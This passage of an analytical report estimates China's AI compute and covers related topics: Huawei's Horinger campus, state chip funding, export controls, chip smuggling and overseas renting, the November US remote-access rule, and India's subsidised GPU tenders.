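Huawei's data centre campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. Huawei doesn't publish how many chips it has there, so Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the number from satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment shows how much power its chips could use. They measured the cooling towers and chillers on each building and left out one zone of the campus that has too little cooling equipment for AI servers. The remaining four buildings have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

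Cottier and Bye judged which buildings were running by looking for water vapour above the towers and for coloured blurs in the images, which show that the fans are turning. They judged three buildings to be running. Epoch AI assumes that about 76 percent of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the area's data centres. This gives 170 megawatts for the three buildings.

Cottier and Bye then inferred which chips each building held from Huawei's estimated sales four months before it opened. They estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

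The central estimate of Horinger's compute is about 7 percent of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2, or 5.5 percent if Colossus 2 has the 1.475 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI lists. Horinger could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about five weeks at 40 percent utilisation, if one developer had the whole campus and the software worked well. China can therefore make enough chips for a large training run. The shortage matters more when many developers need chips at once for training, experiments and serving users.

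Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the fourth building will open in late December 2026, raising the campus's total to about 104,000 H100-equivalents, and that a fifth will raise it to 141,000 in early 2028. The fifth building would add 62 percent to the campus's power but only 36 percent to its compute, because Epoch AI assumes it will hold Ascend 950DTs, which are slower than 910Cs on the H100 scale.

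### The money behind the factories

The Chinese state has spent more than a decade trying to build a chip industry, and its best-known program is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. The finance ministry and several state companies set it up in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. A second round in 2019 raised 204 billion, and a third in 2024 raised 344 billion, about a third of it from large state banks. The three rounds total 687 billion yuan, or about $100 billion at 2026 exchange rates, compared with the $39 billion that the American CHIPS Act set aside for factories. The fund buys shares in companies such as SMIC and CXMT, so it can recover its money if they succeed.

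Since 2020, China has also exempted chip manufacturers using a process of 28 nanometres or finer from its standard 25 percent corporate income tax. The exemption lasts ten years from a manufacturer's first profitable year and requires that it plan to operate for at least 15 years. A new factory losing money on poor yields can't benefit until it makes a profit, so it needs investors who will wait.

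City governments often help fund chip factories by becoming shareholders. In 2017, an investment company owned by the city of Hefei agreed to raise 80 percent of the 18 billion yuan budget for CXMT's planned first factory. The chip designer GigaDevice was to raise the rest. In 2021, Shenzhen agreed to take a stake of up to 23 percent in a $2.35 billion SMIC factory that makes older kinds of chips. Cities that invest early hope to gain jobs and suppliers, and they can sell their shares later.

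Cities that compete for factories may also back bad ones. A district government in Wuhan supported Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor (HSMC), which promised a 128 billion yuan project for advanced chips. The company ran out of money, mortgaged its lithography machine to a bank and closed in 2021 without making chips commercially. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed group that had bought chip companies with borrowed money, defaulted on its bonds in 2020. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained several of the Big Fund's senior managers, and in 2025 a court gave Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption.

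The same system that produced HSMC also produced CXMT, which might not have survived its early losses with only private investors. The Chinese state can raise money for chips and keep raising it after expensive failures. It has been worse at choosing projects, and it cannot buy an extreme ultraviolet machine at any price.

### Do export controls slow China down or speed it up?

McGuire argues that the controls are working because SMIC is stuck at 7-nanometre technology without the most advanced foreign chipmaking machines, and Huawei cannot finish enough chips without foreign memory. He wrote in December 2025, before much of the recent evidence was available, and his central estimate of 400,000 Huawei chips for that year was half of what Epoch AI later found. But a more aggressive forecast he tested, in which Huawei produces about 4 percent of Nvidia's compute in 2026, is close to Epoch AI's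 current figure.

Others think the controls have given Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won otherwise. Nvidia once held about 90 percent of China's AI chip market, which Reuters now values at $50 billion. Chinese buyers had little reason to put up with Huawei's software until they lost access to the best Nvidia chips. SMIC has benefited too. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that its factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 while it raised prices. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), another Global Times article, cites industry observers who think China will keep replacing foreign chips whatever the United States does.

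SMIC's profits are weak evidence about AI processors, however. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, credited the record $3.19 billion in third-quarter revenue partly to power-control chips, specialised memory and controllers, which AI servers need but older processes can make. Hsiao (2026) points out in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that Chinese factories have shown they can make money on such chips, but they still lag in lithography and the most advanced processes. China set up the Big Fund eight years before the 2022 controls, so it would have been trying to replace foreign chips even without the controls, though perhaps less urgently.

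The two views partly concern different controls. Limits on the sale of Nvidia chips create demand for Huawei's, while limits on chipmaking machines and HBM restrict how many Huawei can supply. Guaranteed customers help a chipmaker finance new factories and improve its software, but it still can't increase this year's output if it can't get more HBM. Huawei raised its prices by up to half in the summer of 2026, when Nvidia was still shipping licensed chips to China, so Huawei seems to have been short of parts rather than buyers. H200 imports in that period probably added to China's computing power without taking much business from Huawei.

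Nvidia's decision in November to stop those shipments is another test of what limits Huawei's output. If foreign competition was holding it back, output should rise faster than forecast in 2027. If parts are the limit, Huawei's customers will mostly face higher prices and longer waits. Because Huawei could meet a higher target with smuggled memory, engineers would also have to take the new chips apart, as they did with the 910C, to see whether SMIC made the processors and CXMT the memory.

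Whether the controls help China over a decade depends more on its makers of chipmaking machines. US rules restrict some types of machine but not others, and the unrestricted types include many of the tools for bonding stacked dies together. Chinese customers have been buying more of those tools from abroad. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes them, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. SMIC and CXMT have to buy the restricted types from Chinese toolmakers. If those toolmakers improve faster in the restricted types than in the unrestricted ones, that would be good evidence that the controls speed up self-sufficiency.

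## How does the Chinese state direct data centres and computing time?

Chinese officials finance chip factories and also influence where companies build data centres, which chips they install and what start-ups pay for computing time. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, chooses priority regions for data centres and reviews large projects. The National Data Administration, which answers to the NDRC, is trying to link computing centres into one network. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) sets capacity targets and regulates the state-owned telecoms companies, which build many of the data centres.

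Provinces and cities supply land, power connections, subsidies and often the first customers. They compete for projects because a data centre brings investment quickly and may attract software companies later. According to 张 and 徐 (2026), Jiujiang, a river port in Jiangxi province, subsidises computing and electricity. Its 2 billion yuan ($300 million) industry fund had already paid out more than half its money, mainly for power and computing infrastructure. The Chongqing government's five-year plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), sets a target of core AI industries worth more than 250 billion yuan by 2030.

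### Eastern Data, Western Computing

Most of China's computing demand is in its eastern cities, while land and electricity are cheaper in the west. In February 2022 the NDRC and three other agencies finished approving eight regional hubs for data centres, under a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing. Four hubs serve large populations: the Beijing area, the Yangtze delta around Shanghai, Guangdong, and Chengdu with Chongqing. The other four, in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, were meant for work that can tolerate a short delay.

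Much AI work can be done far from its users. A signal takes about 15 milliseconds to travel 1,500 kilometres through optical fibre and back, which a chatbot user would not notice. Distance matters even less for training, because no user is waiting, provided that all the chips are on the same site.

By the end of June 2026 the eight hubs held nearly 90 percent of China's AI computing power, according to a government research director quoted by Internet Info Agency (2026). This is weak evidence that computing power is moving west, because the hubs include the country's richest regions, where companies would have built anyway. The capacity of Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, is better evidence. 廉 (2026) puts it at 125 exaflops, 96 percent of it for AI. If both figures use the same number format, a city of about 3.5 million people has capacity equal to about 7.5 percent of the national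 total at the end of 2025. Huawei's Horinger campus is in the same area.

### Vouchers for computing time

A computing voucher is a city's promise to pay part of a company's bill for renting AI chips from a data centre. The vouchers help start-ups and also bring customers to data centres that the city may have helped to finance.

Hohhot offers 50 million yuan ($7.5 million) of computing vouchers a year. They come from a 128 million yuan annual fund, which also includes 20 million yuan of vouchers for using AI models. Shenzhen announced a larger scheme in December 2024, with up to 500 million yuan a year for training. The Shenzhen scheme pays up to 50 percent of a contract, or 60 percent for a start-up, with a limit of 10 million yuan per recipient.

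At the American contract price used earlier, Shenzhen's maximum grant of about $1.5 million would buy 630,000 GPU-hours, less than 1 percent of a 10^26 FLOP training run. The city's whole yearly voucher budget would cover less than half of one run. Vouchers can help a small company adapt an existing model or train a modest one, but a frontier developer needs other funding.

### The 2030 target

In September 2026 MIIT published a plan for the information and communications industry from 2026 to 2030. English-language reports, such as OODA Loop's *China targets fourfold boost in AI computing capacity by 2030*, highlighted a target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing power and $532 billion of investment.

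The ministry's document, which 财联社 published in full, puts investment at 3.8 trillion yuan over five years for all information infrastructure, including mobile networks, fibre and satellites, rather than for AI specifically. That is less than 3 percent more than the 3.7 trillion yuan total for the previous five years. It is not all government money, since it includes spending by telecoms operators and the larger internet companies. The dollar figure depends on the exchange rate used. The Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026) converts the total to $566 billion, which is closer to the rate at the time.

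The NDRC uses a different figure, 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks over the same five years. Its spokesperson said this would come mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Outside institutions produced the estimate, according to Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026). It exceeds MIIT's total for all information infrastructure, which includes computing, so the two agencies must be counting different things.

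The 9,800-exaflop target in MIIT's plan is almost certainly in 16-bit numbers. The plan doesn't specify a number format, but its starting figure for 2025 is 1,590 exaflops, the same figure the National Data Administration reported in 16-bit numbers for the end of that year, according to Xinhua. The table converts the official figures into H100s at their 16-bit speed.

| Date | Official AI computing power, exaflops | Equivalent in H100s |
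|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | 9.9 million |

The conversion for December 2025 is reasonably close to the 2 million H100-equivalents implied by Epoch AI's estimates, especially if officials missed many smuggled chips. Earlier official figures do not fit the series. The Fujian government (2025) reported 90 exaflops of AI computing power for the end of 2024, while Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025) gave 788 exaflops for six months later. China cannot have installed that many chips in half a year, so officials probably changed the number format. Agencies still disagree about recent totals. For June 2026, the government research director gave 2,400 exaflops, about 10 percent more than the figure in the table.

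China's target of 9,800 exaflops by the end of 2030 is modest compared with its recent growth. Capacity grew by 177 percent in the year to June 2026, and meeting the target requires growth of only about 40 percent a year. At the pace of early 2026, China would reach it around the end of 2028. If it only just met the target while the world's compute doubled every year, China's share of the total would fall by about four fifths.

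The size of individual clusters matters more for training than total national capacity. China had 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each in mid-2026, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). A site with 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs would need more than a year for the 10^26 FLOP run. MIIT also plans clusters of 100,000 chips or more, and the first made entirely with Chinese chips was operating by July. With 910Cs, a cluster of that size could finish the run in five to six weeks.

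### Steering buyers towards Chinese chips

Beijing has restricted purchases of Nvidia chips mostly through private instructions rather than published rules. In July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. Officials then pressed companies to justify their H20 orders. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China, and customs officers began checking chip shipments more strictly.

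State-funded data centres face tighter limits. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had ordered projects less than 30 percent complete to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects closer to completion. The order guaranteed sales for Huawei and its Chinese competitors, but it did not cover the private data centres where companies such as ByteDance train their models.

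For those companies, the main restriction is on importing chips. Reuters reported that when the United States eased its rules on the H200 in January 2026, Chinese customs officials told import agents that the chip could not enter. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could seek permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should prioritise Chinese chips for inference. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a report in The Information that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.

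This division makes technical sense because Huawei's weaknesses in software and in the links between chips matter more for training than for inference. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* suggests that leading Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives.

The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under case-by-case import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips but that most had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, while the stock of about 600,000 described earlier remained in Hong Kong. One company's 10,000 H200s would need almost ten months for a 10^26 FLOP run. If one developer had all 200,000 that Beijing was considering,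 it could finish the run in about two weeks.

Prices show how much demand Beijing is holding back. In October, a server with eight H200 chips cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, or about $110,000 per chip, roughly three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker Nvidia graphics cards that US rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

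Supporters of the restrictions want Chinese companies to buy and improve domestic chips before Washington can cut off their access to American ones again. Refusing H200s leaves China with less computing power now, because Huawei is short of memory and can't make extra Ascend chips to replace them. A refusal may still lead a developer to adapt its software to Huawei's chips, which would make it easier to buy those chips later.

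### Idle data centres and the national network

Some Chinese data centres have been underused. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many were using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity, and that companies and local governments had cancelled more than 100 projects in eighteen months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Local governments had encouraged construction without knowing who would rent the chips, and some sites were too far from their customers or too small for serious training.

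Incompatible chips make the problem worse. A city may own chips from several manufacturers, each with its own software, and a developer that needs Nvidia chips for a large training run may have no use for this mix. This is how China can have idle machines while H200 prices triple.

The central government responded by checking projects more closely. According to Reuters, the NDRC began a national review and required new projects to show a power contract and expected utilisation before approval. It also barred local governments from taking part in small data centre projects. MIIT promised in August 2025 to guide local governments towards more sensible locations for data centres, and its 2030 plan calls for better use of existing capacity. By September 2026 the ministry could monitor computing power across the country, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

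Officials also want to pool the centres so that a customer in Shanghai can rent idle chips in another province. An official action plan called for common standards and trading platforms by 2026 and a basic nationwide connection between public computing centres by 2028. The NDRC now treats computing as one of six national networks, alongside water and electricity.

A centre in Zhengzhou, in central China, runs one part of this system. It has tens of thousands of Chinese AI chips, takes jobs from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, and distributes work among linked centres. Cao Zhiguang, an executive at the Henan subsidiary of the computer maker Sugon, said in July 2026 that pooling had raised the network's utilisation from under 50 percent to full load. Sugon has an interest in the network's success, and demand for AI grew enormously over the same period, so better scheduling may explain only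 part of the increase. Even perfect scheduling would mainly help with inference and small jobs, not large training runs.

### What private companies decide

Private companies choose which models to train and how much to spend, within the limits on chip imports. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $57 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That total is less than Amazon spent between July and September 2026. ByteDance reportedly planned about 160 billion yuan of capital spending for 2026, and Tencent spent about 77 billion yuan in 2024. DeepSeek publishes no comparable figure.

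Some of these numbers are old, and spending has since risen quickly. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimates that Chinese companies will invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Rhodium puts American data centre investment at about $800 billion. Like the American hyperscalers, China's large internet companies are running out of spare cash. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, down from 170 billion a year earlier.

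Their AI businesses don't yet earn enough to replace that cash. Six leading Chinese firms together earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The table gives annualised figures for September 2026 from 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax are specialist model developers.

| Company | Annualised AI revenue |
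|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Zhipu | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover access to their models through the cloud. They leave out most of what AI adds to the companies' advertising and other businesses, so the two can afford more compute than the table suggests. The four smaller developers have no such businesses to help pay for compute.

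Chinese developers have many users, but few of them pay, and those who do pay little. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million users a month. About 6 percent of users paid for MiniMax's apps in the first nine months of 2025, close to the reported rate for ChatGPT, but a basic plan for MiniMax's video generator costs about 55 yuan ($8) a month, compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus.

Chinese developers also lose sales by releasing open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run. Zhipu released GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026 and at first handled 88 percent of the model's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose between providers. Within 20 days, the model was available from 26 competitors, eight of which charged less, and Zhipu's share had fallen to 22 percent. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend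 on its models.

Low revenue limits how much compute these developers can rent. The six firms' combined annual revenue would be only slightly more than Anthropic spent on compute and related infrastructure between July and September 2026. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) from investors in the first eight months of 2026, compared with about 9 billion yuan in all of 2025. The 2026 total would pay for about eight months of compute at Anthropic's current rate of spending. Rhodium estimates that state funds and related institutions supply about a quarter of direct investment in China's AI industry in 2026. For chips and servers, state-backed investors supply 47 percent and banks, most of them state-owned,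 supply another 14 percent. The state has also become a part-owner of DeepSeek, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

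## How much foreign compute do Chinese developers use?

Chinese developers want more AI chips than Chinese companies can supply. China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) puts demand in 2026 at more than five million chips and Chinese companies' supply at 3.5 million, about a million of which are made abroad. Developers fill part of the gap with American-designed chips that they buy legally, get from smugglers or rent in other countries.

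| Source | H100-equivalents | Status under US law |
|---|---|---|
| H20 chips imported from 2024 to April 2025 | about 220,000 | legal when sold |
| H200 chips delivered to mainland China in 2026 | probably tens of thousands | legal with a licence |
| Chips smuggled by the end of 2025 | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | illegal |
| Chips rented abroad in 2026 | about 1 million, very uncertain | mostly legal until 19 November 2026; large sites now need a licence |

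### Chips bought legally

China imported almost $18 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips before the United States restricted them, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Because the H20 is slow at arithmetic, these chips provided only about 11 percent of the compute in China at the end of 2025. The same money would have bought about 530,000 H100s at their launch price, with more than twice the computing power. This comparison slightly understates the H20's value because it ignores the chip's fast memory.

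Subtracting the H20s and the smuggled chips from China's total of about 2 million H100-equivalents leaves roughly 1.1 million. This remainder includes Chinese chips and the A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold legally until October 2023.

Beijing began letting AI companies buy Nvidia H200 chips in July 2026. Analysts told The Star that the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" (*Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200*, 2026). If Beijing admitted all 600,000 H200s that are reportedly in Hong Kong, they would add almost as much compute as smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

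### Two ways to count smuggled chips

Taking controlled chips to China without a licence breaks US law, but selling them inside China is legal. Reporters have therefore been able to interview sellers, and Epoch AI could estimate the size of the trade using both the chips that left legitimate supply chains and the chips on sale in China.

The first estimate starts with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of this total. In the first, US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, equal to about 141,000 H100s, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of them in China. In the second, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, had imported at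 least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100s. Both cases were still allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate.

Epoch AI then allows for undetected cases by assuming that investigators and reporters find about a quarter of diverted chips, a rate it bases partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. At that rate, 282,000 known chips would imply 1.1 million in all. Discounts for false allegations and for chips that never reached China cut this by about half, to a median of 530,000. The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible, and the estimate varies eightfold across that range.

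For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. *The Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in 2024 and *The New York Times* nearly 100. Sales per seller are much less certain, and Epoch AI's range is from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It adds an allowance for companies that arrange their own imports and gets a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

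Epoch AI averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion cases, and gets 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. The estimates' agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because both depend on investigative journalism and count some of the same chips. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only if the two estimates go wrong for different reasons. The true range of uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

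An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same period. The two estimates are closer in the number of chips, 378,000 against 466,000, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were fast Blackwells. ChinaTalk built on a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI took part of its resale model from the same work.

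Newer evidence suggests that many cases had gone unnoticed. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found more diverted chips in six months of Chinese government records and in trade data. It counted only chips that the documents named, so it considers its total almost certainly too low. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on preventing chip trafficking, reports that on 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over servers worth more than $300 million that were allegedly sent to China. Epoch AI's April list does not include that case. Investigators usually uncover such cases months or years later, so they may not learn of much of what was smuggled in 2026 until 2027 or 2028.

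### The Malaysian trade gap

Customs records can be used to check estimates of smuggling without relying on informants or prosecutors. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, leaving $3.2 billion unexplained. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

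Smuggled chips may not account for the whole gap. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the declared destination, so lawful trade through a third country can also produce a mismatch. Some of the servers may have contained no AI chips. But the gap is about the size one would expect if Epoch AI's estimate were roughly right and Malaysia were one of several routes.

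### Chips rented abroad

Chips rented abroad never enter China, so customs records cannot show who uses them. The most widely quoted estimate comes from an October 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP). IFP estimated that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad in 2026 and projected that they would rent 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *The Wall Street Journal* and the *South China Morning Post* have both reported estimates from the IFP report, so their articles do not independently confirm it. IFP made the projection before the November rule and used it to argue for tighter limits on remote access.

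IFP estimates the compute available to Chinese developers at 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, with 24 percent rented abroad and 22 percent smuggled, according to 정 (2026), in *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. China's dependence on Nvidia is higher than the 46 percent that some headlines report by adding these two shares, because the sum leaves out Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally. IFP expects US-designed chips from all sources to supply about 65 percent of the 2027 total, according to ServerNews (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

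The share that IFP attributes to smuggling is about 1 million H100-equivalents. If that figure and Epoch AI's median are both right, smugglers brought in roughly 350,000 more during 2026.

Other estimates of renting are similar but no firmer. ChinaTalk's simulation also gave about 1 million H100-equivalents, out of a total of 2.7 million for Chinese developers. A colleague who counted workloads instead of chips put the total at 2.8 million in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, but admitted to much more guesswork, so the close match may be luck. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, sets bounds of 670,000 and 9 million. The lower bound is based on reported deals. The upper bound is what Chinese companies could be renting from the capacity left over by American AI laboratories, and the post calls it far too high. BIS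 gave no figure for the compute involved when it announced its rule, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). ChinaTalk argues that Washington will not have a reliable number until cloud companies must identify their customers.

ByteDance is Oracle's largest customer, according to SemiAnalysis. The largest cluster it rents from Oracle, in Southeast Asia, may have reached the equivalent of 250,000 Nvidia B300s, or roughly 600,000 H100s, in the summer of 2026. If so, it has more than seven times the estimated compute of Huawei's Horinger campus and could finish the 10^26 FLOP run described earlier in about five days. Tencent has agreed to lease 100,000 GPUs from Oracle in the same region, and China Money Network reports that Alibaba is pursuing similar deals.

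Moonshot, a much smaller company, also appears to have relied on a foreign site. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused it of training its Kimi K3 model on a cluster of Nvidia GB300s in Thailand to get around US export controls. China's foreign ministry replied the next day that China's progress came from self-reliance and openness, and that China opposed using technology and trade as political weapons. By early August BIS was mapping how Chinese developers rented Nvidia chips abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

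Renting in Thailand was not in itself illegal. A Chinese company could lawfully send work to a foreign data centre unless it was on a US blacklist or lied about who it was, according to the Chinese magazine Caijing (2026) in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*. People in the industry told Caijing that many developers therefore train their models abroad and run them for users in China, since weaker chips are enough for running them. Foreign sites probably supply more than 24 percent of the compute that Chinese developers use for training, because much of the domestic compute goes to inference.

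### What the November rule puts at risk

The clusters that ByteDance and Tencent rent from Oracle are hundreds of times larger than the new rule's licensing threshold of about 760 H100s. The table shows how much compute Chinese developers would have at the end of 2027 if IFP's other projections held.

| Renting at the end of 2027 | Rented, millions of H100-equivalents | Total, millions of H100-equivalents |
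|---|---|---|
| Grows as IFP projected before the rule | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Stops completely | 0 | 6.0 |

The rule could leave Chinese developers with between a fifth and a third less compute than they would otherwise have had, though still more than in 2026. The loss could be smaller because BIS may grant licences and ByteDance can keep renting chips for its recommendation systems. Some of the demand could also shift to smuggled chips, as it probably did when the US government restricted H20 exports in 2025.

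Suppliers reacted within days. Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a *Financial Times* report that 정 cites. Damac, an Emirati company that has reportedly supplied Alibaba with Nvidia computing power, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect.

Moonshot thinks that losing foreign compute would lengthen the gap between its major models from six months to a year or more, because Chinese chips alone could not meet its needs. Reuters reported that Zhipu was having trouble with GLM-5.5, which was due in November. The rule is very unlikely to be the main cause, since the model should have been almost finished when the rule took effect. Zhipu may have lost access to foreign chips earlier, as providers grew nervous about the BIS review, or the trouble may have nothing to do with compute.

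Host governments want data centre investment without losing their own supply of chips. In the Malaysian state of Johor, contracted data centre capacity grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, some of it for Chinese users. Malaysia's trade minister told the *Financial Times* in March 2025 that Washington wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that he had set up a task force to tighten the rules (Fortune, 2025). That June, according to Fortune, the government began checking reports that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives of training data to build models in Malaysian data centres and take them home. Other governments have objected to the bill in Congress that would extend export controls to remote access. The Carnegie Endowment describes them as wary of giving Washington such broad power over a cross-border service.

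### Signs to watch for in early 2027

The rule's first test is 17 February 2027, the licensing deadline for existing data centres with large Chinese customers. Oracle's position will matter most. Its American ownership does not exempt it, so it must get a licence, shrink its Chinese contracts or give up new chips for those sites. If BIS licenses the ByteDance and Tencent clusters as they stand, the rule will have done little beyond giving the US government more information about them.

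If Chinese tenants are leaving, prices should change before any models do. Rents for Nvidia chips in Malaysia should fall, and the price of H200s in mainland China, already about $110,000 each in October, should rise further. A rise in the Chinese price alone would be weak evidence, because Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments to China in the same month as the rule, which could also raise the price.

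A wider gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs figures would suggest that smuggling was replacing renting. BIS is preparing for that possibility by posting more export control officers abroad. It planned to have 20 by the end of 2026, up from eight in 2025, and wants 65 a year later if Congress funds them. Any effect on the release dates of new Chinese models will take longer to appear, because developers can still release models they trained abroad before the rule.

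## How does India's subsidised pool of AI chips work?

Money limits Indian companies' access to AI chips more than US export rules do. The Indian government's main response is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore over five years. A crore is 10 million, so this is about $1.15 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar. Anthropic would spend that much on compute in eleven days at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

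The Mission also pays for datasets, training courses and start-up finance, but compute has the largest share of its budget, ₹4,563 crore, according to a white paper by Jain and Thakur for the government's Principal Scientific Adviser. At the H100 price in the Mission's tenders, that sum would pay in full for about 300 million GPU-hours, or four training runs of 10^26 FLOP. The planned budget is therefore large enough to train a model near the frontier, but the government has spent little of it so far.

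### How the tenders work

Cloud companies, rather than the government, buy and own the chips in the pool, and run them in their own data centres. IndiaAI, a unit of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), invites the companies through a tender to offer chips at an hourly price. The scheme resembles the computing vouchers of Chinese cities, except that the Indian government also uses the tender to hold down the price.

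IndiaAI opened its first tender in August 2024 and received 19 bids by the November deadline, according to MeitY's *IndiaAI Mission* (2024). Ten bidders qualified. MeitY told Parliament in *Fund of Funds to Support Development of AI Infrastructure* (2025) that they had proposed 18,693 GPUs, almost twice the target of 10,000, and had already installed 14,461 of them.

The lowest bid for each type of chip becomes its price, known as L1, and other companies can join by matching it. The ten bidders offered only 14,517 GPUs on those terms, according to MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025). Since February 2025, companies have been able to make new offers every quarter, but only at or below the existing L1 price. A second round raised the total to 34,333 GPUs in May 2025, and the total reached 38,231 by March 2026.

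This method gives users low prices but can reward companies that bid before they have any chips. Cyfuture made the lowest bid in every category it entered in the second round, including ₹153 an hour for an H100. By mid-2025 it had installed only 4 percent of its GPUs, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*. A company without chips can bid low in the hope that they will get cheaper, and its bid then limits what companies with working chips can charge.

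### From request to allocation

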